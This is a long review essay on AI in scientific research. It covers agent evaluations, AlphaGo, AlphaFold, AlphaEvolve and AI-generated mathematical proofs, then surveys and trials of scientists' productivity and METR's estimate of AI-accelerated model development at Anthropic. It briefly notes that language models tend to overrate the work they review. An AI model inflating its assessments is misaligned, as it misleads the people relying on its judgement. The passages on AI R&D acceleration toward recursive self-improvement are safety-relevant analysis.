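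This explanation fits the results, but the studies differed in too many other ways to prove it. They covered different subjects, used different human standards, and may have differed greatly in the cost of a single experiment. A more convincing test would give agents the same question twice, once with a score that the original authors designed and once without.

The two studies in which the agents did worst also had very small samples. InnovationEval covers one human method. The shadow evaluations cover two papers, with five runs in all, including two early trials without the model's extended reasoning. Neither study is large enough to show how often agents would fail on a wider range of questions.

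Both may already be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, beat the best human experts at designing experiments in Sherburn's test, though only on problems that someone else had set. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities AI research depends on were also getting harder to measure. InnovationEval shows one reason. By the time Epoch had finished testing two models, their successors had probably been trained on the answer, so the test needs a new, unpublished discovery for each generation of models.

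## Does AI do better by copying scientists or by working in other ways?

Station's supervisor, Co-Scientist's debates and the Virtual Lab's team meetings all copy how people work in laboratories. The history of AI gives some reason to doubt this approach.

The best-known argument against copying scientists comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, who helped develop reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computing had beaten, by a large margin, methods with human knowledge built in. One of his examples is chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed the researchers who had tried to build in how people understand the game.

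Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to treat the computing they have as fixed, which leaves human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computing becomes available. Suppose expert rules make a program as good as a plain search with four times the computing, but prevent it from benefiting from more. If the price of computing halves every two years, a plain search on the same budget will match the program after four years and then outperform it.

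### Go with and without human games

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, began by copying people. Its developers trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the players' next move 57% of the time. They then improved it by having it play against itself and combined it with a search through possible continuations.

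AlphaGo Zero (2017) was given the rules but no human games. It started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Its network design was also better, so the score alone doesn't show that human games had held the older program back. But the developers trained another network of the new design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, yet the self-taught one was beating it within a day of training.

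Learning without human examples is usually harder in science than in Go. Two Go programs that play at random still finish their game and one of them wins, so they have a result to learn from at the start. A program that strings together random symbols would almost never prove an interesting theorem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Language models avoid this problem by imitating human writing, including textbooks and proofs, before they practise on problems that a verifier can mark. AlphaGo likewise imitated human games before it practised against itself, unlike AlphaGo Zero.

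The bitter lesson is therefore a weak argument against learning from people, but a stronger one against designing an AI scientist by hand. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that a general-purpose model disproved a longstanding conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or tailored it to search through proof strategies. Sutton also ends his essay by asking for AI that can discover things as people do, rather than AI that contains what people have already discovered. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2025) asks which problems the lesson holds for, and scientific results since AlphaGo partly answer that question.

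### AlphaFold and the laboratories that use it

To predict a protein's shape, AlphaFold 2 looks up related amino-acid sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit without a matching change in the other. A neural network combines these hints with what it has learned from known structures and outputs the position of each atom. In a blind test in 2020, the typical error in the protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of an atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large.

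AlphaFold did not copy any biologist's procedure, but it depended heavily on biologists' work. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Biologists also had the idea of linking a protein's evolution to its shape. The network's designers built in some geometry, such as the rule that the distances between any three points must be consistent.

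AlphaFold 2's predictions of protein shapes seem to have encouraged laboratory measurements rather than replaced them. The Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, found in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. These structures were also more likely to differ from known ones. A likely reason is that X-ray measurements of a crystal record only part of the information needed to reconstruct a protein's shape, and a good prediction can help supply the rest. But the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold may already have been more ambitious, so the 40% may overstate its effect.

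Scientists still need measurements, even when they have predictions. In 2023 Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 maps from X-ray experiments. The average correlation between prediction and map was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for structures that people had fitted to the same data. Some predictions were wrong even in places where AlphaFold's confidence scores were high. The team recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses.

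In 2024 Deneke, Blaha and colleagues used AlphaFold in this way to study fertilisation. They looked for proteins that might join two others known to sit on the surface of sperm, and AlphaFold picked out Tmem81. The team then showed that male fish and mice without it are infertile. The biologists chose the question and did the experiments, and used AlphaFold to narrow down the candidates.

### AlphaEvolve's cycle

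Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for better computer programs. It works like this:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes code that scores any version.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of its earlier programs and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
3. Language models suggest changes.
4. The scoring code runs each new program.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the programs that score well or differ usefully from the others, and returns to step 2.

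The language models supply ideas they learned from human code, so the changes are much better than random ones. The rest of the cycle resembles breeding more than research, because AlphaEvolve doesn't need a theory of why a change helps as long as the score goes up.

The developers tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers, here complex numbers) with 48 multiplications. Applying the mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. A scheduling rule it wrote recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average.

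Unlike most developers of AI scientists, AlphaEvolve's team tested their system by removing its parts one at a time. On the two problems they tested, results got worse when the system didn't build on earlier programs, had no background information in its prompt, or used only a small language model. So both the search and the model's knowledge helped.

AlphaEvolve works only on problems for which someone can write code to score solutions. It can find a better algorithm, but no number of failed attempts would prove that none exists.

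### The mathematics of 2026

Models that write proofs don't have this limit. In computer science, the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices:

steps ≈ n^ω

The method taught in school for multiplying two matrices takes work proportional to n³, where n is the width of each matrix, so doubling the width means eight times as much work. Strassen's method reduces this to seven times. In November 2026, an OpenAI system proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, which means about 4.8 times as much work. The theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the proof that no method can do better than by the number itself. Such a proof had seemed almost as hard as resolving P versus NP, the most famous open problem in the field.

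Another result from that week shows how AI can reuse an old human method. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. Computers can quickly compute the determinant of a large matrix, but nobody had found a quick way to compute the permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that no quick way exists for circuits that only add and multiply. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both proofs seem to compress the problem and then use diagonalization, the old trick of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme mathematicians had developed for this question.

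#### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents found their proof in 88 hours. After hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI's researchers had a new model try all the open ones and some easier problems. They had some groups of agents try to prove that smooth flow never breaks down, and others try to prove that it can.

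One of the easier problems involved the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding tool to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. Another model then translated the proof into Lean.

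If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 agent-hours, compared with about 5,000 for Euler. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Gasarch's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) cites reports of around $15 million.

People made the decisions that a laboratory head usually makes. They chose the problems, noticed that one line of work had succeeded, moved resources to it and had the groups share ideas. People had also identified a promising approach. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa saw that an often-overlooked part of the equations might be enough to break them. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic spent about a year pursuing this approach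 with Anthropic's models and solved a version of the Euler problem in August. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning of their method. OpenAI denies seeing any of the pair's unpublished work but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

OpenAI did not describe a comparison run with fewer agents or without this guidance, so nobody can say how much either one contributed.

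#### Minimum spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, like the layout that joins a set of towns with the least cable. The fastest earlier method without random choices took time proportional to n × α(n), where n is the size of the network and α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a method without random choices that takes time proportional to n alone. This makes little practical difference, but the problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it.

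In a passage Aaronson quotes, the three write that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three checked the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it. This reverses the usual division of labour, in which a senior researcher has the idea and a junior colleague works out the details.

Other papers from the same month divided the work differently. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which cites the spanning-tree result, credits two OpenAI models with help on some of its proofs and on the writing. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) starts from Prim's algorithm, a textbook method that begins at one point and repeatedly adds the shortest link to a new one. It runs Prim's algorithm on small sets of points on separate machines, and stops each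 run before it could pick a link that a run on all the points wouldn't.

The table compares what went into five of these results.

| | From people | Scale | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules and network design | 4.9 million games | Who won each game |
| AlphaFold 2 | Measured structures, ideas about evolution and geometry | Training on about 170,000 structures | Structures it had not seen |
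| AlphaEvolve | Starting program, scoring code, and the human code its models learned from | Many rounds of proposed programs | The scoring code |
| Navier–Stokes | Existing mathematics, choice of problem, guidance | About 10,000 agents | Lean |
| Spanning trees | Existing mathematics, checking and rewriting | One model on high-effort settings | The three researchers |

None of these systems imitates a particular scientist, and only the Navier–Stokes run was organised much like a laboratory. But all except AlphaGo Zero learned from many human results. The spanning-tree result shows that a model can produce a major idea without a huge team of agents or an automatic checker, provided experts are willing to check the argument.

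### Claude-shaped science

Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, has tried both treating a model like a person and looking for work that suits it better. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how he supervised Claude like a graduate student on a particle physics calculation. The project took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through 110 drafts.

Schwartz (2026), in *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post on Anthropic's website, takes the opposite approach. He let Claude find "Claude-shaped" problems, which suit the abilities of current models. This led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Because similar calculations turn up in unrelated subjects, Claude found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields.

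One of these uses was an equation that the ecologist Rampal Etienne published in 2005. It tests the theory that chance alone, rather than differences between species, explains the changing mix of trees in a forest. *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the equation took too much computing to use on a large scale, though ecologists had other ways to study the theory. The new calculation, using data from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, indicated that the mix of species changes 4.5 times faster than the theory allows.

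A human specialist rarely knows enough about a dozen fields to notice that they share a calculation, so Claude's ability to find such connections is a real advantage of working differently from people. However, many of the connections it found were correct but scientifically unremarkable at first. Schwartz had to work with experts in each field, who steered the toolkit towards questions their colleagues cared about.

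Another physics example avoids this difficulty because a person picked the problem. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes a challenge that von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, had set AI companies. He asked them to do a calculation that physicists knew how to do in principle but that seemed out of reach. He chose to test computation because it is hard to know in advance how difficult a new idea will be to find. Claude completed the calculation about a month later.

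### Are solved problems what mathematicians want?

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were approaching the subject. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major problems but argues that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding.

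The proxy used to work because people couldn't solve a famous problem without new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. The medallists fear that if machines supply the answers, mathematicians will get more and more true statements without the ideas or the trained people that used to come with them.

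Some evidence supports this worry. Gasarch, a computer scientist, wrote that most of the papers OpenAI released in October were hard to read, even for experts. Aaronson trusts the companies' proofs but expects that it may take years to understand them.

The best reply comes from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agrees that understanding is what matters, but says mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He argues that mathematicians can build on a machine's proof in the same way and choose which parts are worth understanding. In the same post, the mathematician Levent Doğan adds that universities and journals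 rewarded people for output long before AI got good at producing it.

People can also gain understanding from an AI's work. Lee (2026) reports in *Claude’s Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is ‘Essentially Correct,’ Physicists Say* that the physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi were stuck on a problem about how disordered systems suddenly become rigid. Claude's first proof had many errors, but they saw that its approach was promising and worked their way to a surprisingly simple solution. Claude also wrote a more readable version of one of OpenAI's October proofs when Gasarch's co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked for one.

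These examples show that a machine's proof needn't end the search for understanding, but they don't answer the medallists' point about students. Parisi and Zamponi could recognise a good idea in a faulty proof because they had decades of practice. If students stop working through hard problems, fewer people may be able to do this in future.

### Which problems still need human judgement?

Copying scientists' methods seems least necessary when a computer can check answers easily and a system can make a great many attempts. For example, when Chen and colleagues' agents could get a quick score, starting from a human idea made little difference. Learning from scientists' results is still useful in such cases because it gives the search a good place to start.

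Human-like judgement matters more when each test takes longer. Suppose one in 1,000 ideas works. If a test takes a second on a computer, a program can try them all in 17 minutes, so it doesn't need to judge which are promising. If a test takes a week at a laboratory bench, trying them all one after another would take 19 years. Someone who could narrow the list to 20 without losing the good idea would cut that to 20 weeks. A program might not have to copy people to get this judgement, since AlphaFold can also shorten a list of candidates. But AlphaFold needed about 170,000 reliable examples, and most fields have no comparable record of which projects succeed.

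The case for copying scientists is strongest when choosing a question and deciding what counts as a good answer. More computing can't settle whether ecologists should care about a calculation or whether mathematicians have learned anything from a proof, because that depends on what they already know and want to find out. An AI system would have to learn this from them or keep asking, as Schwartz did. Once they have chosen a question, it might not have to copy how they work.

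## How much more do scientists produce when they use AI?

Few scientists have 10,000 agents to work with. Most use a chatbot or a coding tool for part of the day, and they care about uplift, which is how much more a person or team produces with AI than they would doing the same work without it. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can watch a scientist do the same week's work both ways. In surveys, scientists guess how the week would have gone without AI. Studies of publication records compare scientists who use AI with those who don't, but the two groups may differ in other ways too. Experiments avoid both problems by choosing at random when people may use AI, but few have been done, and the most informative ones studied programmers.

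### What scientists report

Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

Scientists surveyed for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) said AI saves them an average of just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech carried out the study, and its three leaders all have posts at Google or Google DeepMind, which make the Gemini models. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the team recruited the 637 scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

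Of the scientists who save time, 89% said they spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and 46% said they spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already account for this, someone who spends a quarter of them on checking is left with a little over five. 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, so some of the saved time seems to go into ideas that then wait for an experiment.

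OpenAI's figures are much higher. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists in a programme that gives researchers free access to OpenAI's models. All three authors work for the company, one as a paid contractor. They also surveyed 251 participants. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that these scientists estimated the same work at the same quality would take 1.9 times as long without AI. They had applied for more access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for a survey about it, so they were probably keener on it than most. The estimate was highest for writing research software, at 2.83 times, and lowest for administration, at 1.35, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study. About 45% said the time needed to check and correct answers was a difficulty.

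The two surveys are hard to reconcile. A scientist who works 45 hours a week and saves seven would need 52 hours without AI, or about 1.16 times as long. At 1.9 times as long, the same work would take more than 85 hours. OpenAI's figure is an average over eight kinds of research work, and scientists may not spend equal time on each. A few very large answers can also raise an average like this. If nine people gained nothing and a tenth person claimed to work ten times as fast, the mean would be 1.9.

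OpenAI also analysed about 580,000 of the participants' messages from August and September 2026. To protect privacy, a program sorted the messages without anyone reading them, so nobody could check the sorting by hand. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, and requests for the AI to carry out research from start to finish made up only 0.4%. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) is a similar study of 207,000 sessions. Such data are better than scientists' memories for finding out what they use AI for, but they don't measure how much more the scientists achieve.

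Nearly all of the 250 scientists who answered a question about future discoveries expected AI to speed up an important discovery in their field that would otherwise take ten years. This is a forecast, not a measurement. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of *Nature*'s news story, reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the reported productivity gains because people, especially AI enthusiasts, judge their own productivity badly.

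### What scientists publish

Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), examined 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to detect AI use from a paper's title and abstract, and it flagged 310,957 papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

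The study covers 45 years, and most of the AI in it was not a chatbot. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that recognise images. A geologist who used one of these to classify satellite pictures in 2012 counts as an AI user, but one who polished every paper with ChatGPT in 2024 without mentioning it does not. The threefold difference is therefore weak evidence of how much more a scientist would produce with a language model today.

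The difference in output also doesn't measure the effect of giving an average scientist AI. People with large datasets, skilled students and plenty of money find it easier to take up new methods, and they would publish more anyway. Counting adds another bias, because AI use shows up in these records only when a paper mentions it, so people with more papers have more chances to be counted as AI users. If AI papers, which make up 0.75% of the total, were scattered among scientists at random, someone with five papers would have a 4% chance of having at least one, and someone with 50 would have a 31% chance. AI users would then be more prolific on average even if AI had no effect.

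Hao and colleagues tried to account for selection by comparing scientists with similar early careers, and the AI users still produced more. They take this as a sign that AI itself contributes, but accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Two scientists with the same record at 30 may still differ in ambition, or one may have just joined a laboratory with much better data.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied language models specifically, and compared each scientist with their own past. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on three large servers. Their method had four steps:

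1. Take abstracts from before 2023, when hardly anyone wrote with a language model, and have GPT-3.5 rewrite them.
2. Compare how often each word appears in the two versions, and use the differences to flag later abstracts that a model probably helped to write.
3. Treat an author's first flagged paper as the date they adopted AI.
4. Compare how the author's output changed after that date with the change for similar authors who had no flagged papers.

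Output rose by 36% on the preprint server for mathematics, physics and related subjects, 53% on the one for biology and 60% on the one for social science. Shockley's model would predict a gain of about this size if AI made researchers 50% better at one of his eight hurdles. In those years, AI probably helped most with writing.

This design removes fixed differences between people, such as talent, but not changes that happen at the same time as adoption. For example, a biologist might win a large grant, hire two researchers and soon have more results than time to write them up. The biologist could then start drafting papers with ChatGPT and publish twice as many as before, mainly because of the grant. Authors also can't be flagged unless they submit a paper, so the supposed date of adoption always falls when they are active. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They add that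 their detector misses authors who heavily edit the model's text and can't tell which coauthor used it.

### When good writing becomes cheap

Even if AI caused all of the increase, the additional papers may be weaker than the old ones. By making it easy to write well, AI also makes it harder to tell good papers from bad ones. Suppose half of the papers a journal receives report careful work, and that without AI, 80% of the careful papers and 20% of the careless ones are well written. An editor who sees a well-written paper can then be 80% confident that the work was careful. Once AI makes every paper well written, the editor can be only 50% confident, the same as before reading the paper.

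Kusumegi and colleagues measured how complex the writing in papers was from the length of sentences and words, and used publication in a journal or at a conference by June 2024 as a rough sign of quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Perhaps people with strong results simplify the model's prose, while people with weak results leave it alone.

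Publication is a poor measure of quality, especially when some of the papers had only a few months to get through review. But the conference scores don't depend on how long publication takes, which makes the reversal more believable. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors who can no longer rely on the writing will pay more attention to famous names and universities, which would strengthen the Matthew effect. Reviewers may not restore the old standard either, since more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used AI to evaluate manuscripts, and language models tend to rate work too highly.

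### Are scientists working on fewer topics?

Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics. They had a model convert each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects lie close together, like towns on a map. For a batch of papers, they then calculated

range = greatest distance from any paper to the centre of the batch

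The typical batch of AI papers had a range 4.63% smaller than that of a batch of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers were most common where plenty of data already existed. A topic's popularity and its priority for funders seemed to make almost no difference. This fits Bisht and colleagues' worry about researchers who pursue what is easy to measure.

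Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular problem without building on each other's work.

But the 4.63% doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower. It compares AI papers with other papers, and adding a narrow group of papers to the literature doesn't reduce the range of topics covered. That range shrinks only if scientists give up other topics to write the AI papers. Any group of papers that share a method should also look somewhat narrow, because their abstracts use some of the same words. Papers that all used electron microscopes might look narrow for the same reason.

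Language models may widen what scientists read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted them became about 12% more likely to cite books and cited newer work, with no shift towards famous papers. They also used the launch of Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023 as a natural experiment. Afterwards, people who reached papers through Bing opened books 26% more often than people who came through Google, and found papers with fewer citations. Scientists could still choose the same few problems even if they read more widely. The findings about hypotheses are more worrying, because models from different companies tend to suggest similar ideas.

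### Experiments with programmers

Chance decides who uses AI in a randomised experiment, so ambition and money can't explain the result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran the best-known one for METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, in large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Those who could mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The team then estimated

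change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without it) − 1

after adjusting for how long the programmers had expected each task to take. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

AI lengthened the programmers' work by 19%, though they had expected it to shorten the work by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20%. On a task that would take an hour without AI, they took about 71 minutes with it but thought they had taken 48. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would shorten the work by nearly 40%.

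The programmers knew their projects very well, and those projects had strict standards. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could still help in other settings, and earlier experiments with simpler, artificial tasks had found time savings of 21% and 56%. The slowdown is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The gap between believed and measured time savings may last longer, because it comes from how people judge their own time. If the scientists in OpenAI's survey overestimated AI's benefit by the same proportion, their 1.9 would be about 1.3, and Google's seven hours saved would become a loss. Nobody knows whether scientists make errors that large, and the surveys can't rule it out.

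METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported the results:

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later estimates are consistent with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take AI two hours and a person 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

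Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, five of them take nine hours each and the other five take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55. If the programmer leaves the two-hour tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 10% instead of 45%.

Some programmers also didn't finish tasks when the coin flip meant they couldn't use AI. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing people and tasks. It estimated a speedup of 20%, using assumptions that deliberately favoured large effects. The 20% is therefore not a best guess,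 and the correction depends on assumptions about work that nobody timed.

Scientists in OpenAI's survey reported the largest gain in programming, which is one part of many scientists' work. They may well gain more from AI than METR's programmers did, because those programmers had spent five years on the same million lines of code, which few biologists have done. We need separate evidence to judge how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies, because that research is largely programming.

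Less is known about laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, and newer models may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that gains in desk work will carry over to the laboratory.

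### Do the strongest researchers gain the most?

If AI helped the best researchers more than the rest, it could speed up discovery without copying them. The idea that good judgement makes AI more useful is plausible, but the 2024 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* does not support it. The paper reported that when a company's materials laboratory used an AI tool, the top scientists gained most because they were better at judging which of the tool's suggestions to test. In May 2025 MIT, where the paper's author had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

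In most of the remaining evidence, AI helps weaker or less experienced people more, although little of this evidence concerns research. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies of workers using generative AI tended to find larger gains for the less experienced, narrowing the gap between them and the best. In their own trial, AI slowed experts down, but there were no beginners to compare them with. The novices in the laboratory trial didn't clearly benefit either, and that trial had no experts.

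The clearest difference among scientists is by language. Kusumegi and colleagues used names and institutions to estimate who was likely to be a native English speaker. Output rose by 43 to 89%, depending on the server, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24 to 46% for authors with European names in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to native language, and this comparison has the same selection problems as the overall result. But it makes sense that a writing tool would be most useful to scientists who had struggled to write in English. This doesn't show that AI helps weaker scientists more, because a brilliant chemist may write poor English.

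Early-career scientists are another group who might catch up. Hao and colleagues found that those who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't. Selection could explain this difference too. Teams on AI papers averaged 2.0 early-career scientists, compared with 2.9 on other papers, so the ones who did well may have been competing for fewer places.

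None of these studies sorted researchers by anything like Q, the personal factor in Sinatra and colleagues' model of citations. In that model, writing more papers helps high-Q scientists far more than low-Q ones. So AI could help weaker researchers with each task at least as much as it helps the best ones and still widen the lead of the best, provided the additional papers were as good as the old ones.

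To measure this, someone would have to give AI to a randomly chosen half of a group of scientists whose track records are known, and have experts judge the work without knowing who had used AI. METR's recruitment problems suggest that it is already getting hard to find people willing to work without it.

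## How much has AI sped up the development of AI?

AI development is probably the kind of research that AI can speed up most. Nearly all the work happens on computers, so nobody has to grow cells or wait for mice to age. Researchers can often test an idea by training a small model and reading its score. They also get the newest models first. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff can use models that the company hasn't released, and Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production software. But large training runs still take a long time, and researchers have to share the chips.

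### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the analysis. METR saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try them.

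Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate wouldn't have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

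### From a steeper line to an acceleration factor

To get such a factor, one fits a line to the scores before the change and another to the scores after it:

acceleration factor = points per year after ÷ points per year before

Suppose the best model scores 100 in October 2024, 115 in October 2025 and 144 in October 2026. The index rose 15 points in the first year and 29 in the second, so the factor is 29 ÷ 15, or about 1.9. At the old pace, the company wouldn't have reached 144 until about September 2027.

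This calculation assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down. If points above 115 were half as hard to gain, the 29 new points would be worth 14.5 old ones and there would be no acceleration. METR tried several assumptions about how task difficulty varies, and the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

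A single large jump can also look like a faster pace. In the example, the index could have jumped 5 points when one unusually good model arrived and then risen 24 points over the year. It would still reach 144, but the underlying pace would be only 1.6 times the old one. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well.

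Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and the pace hadn't otherwise changed. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, and including them raised Anthropic's earlier published estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

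### How much of it is due to AI?

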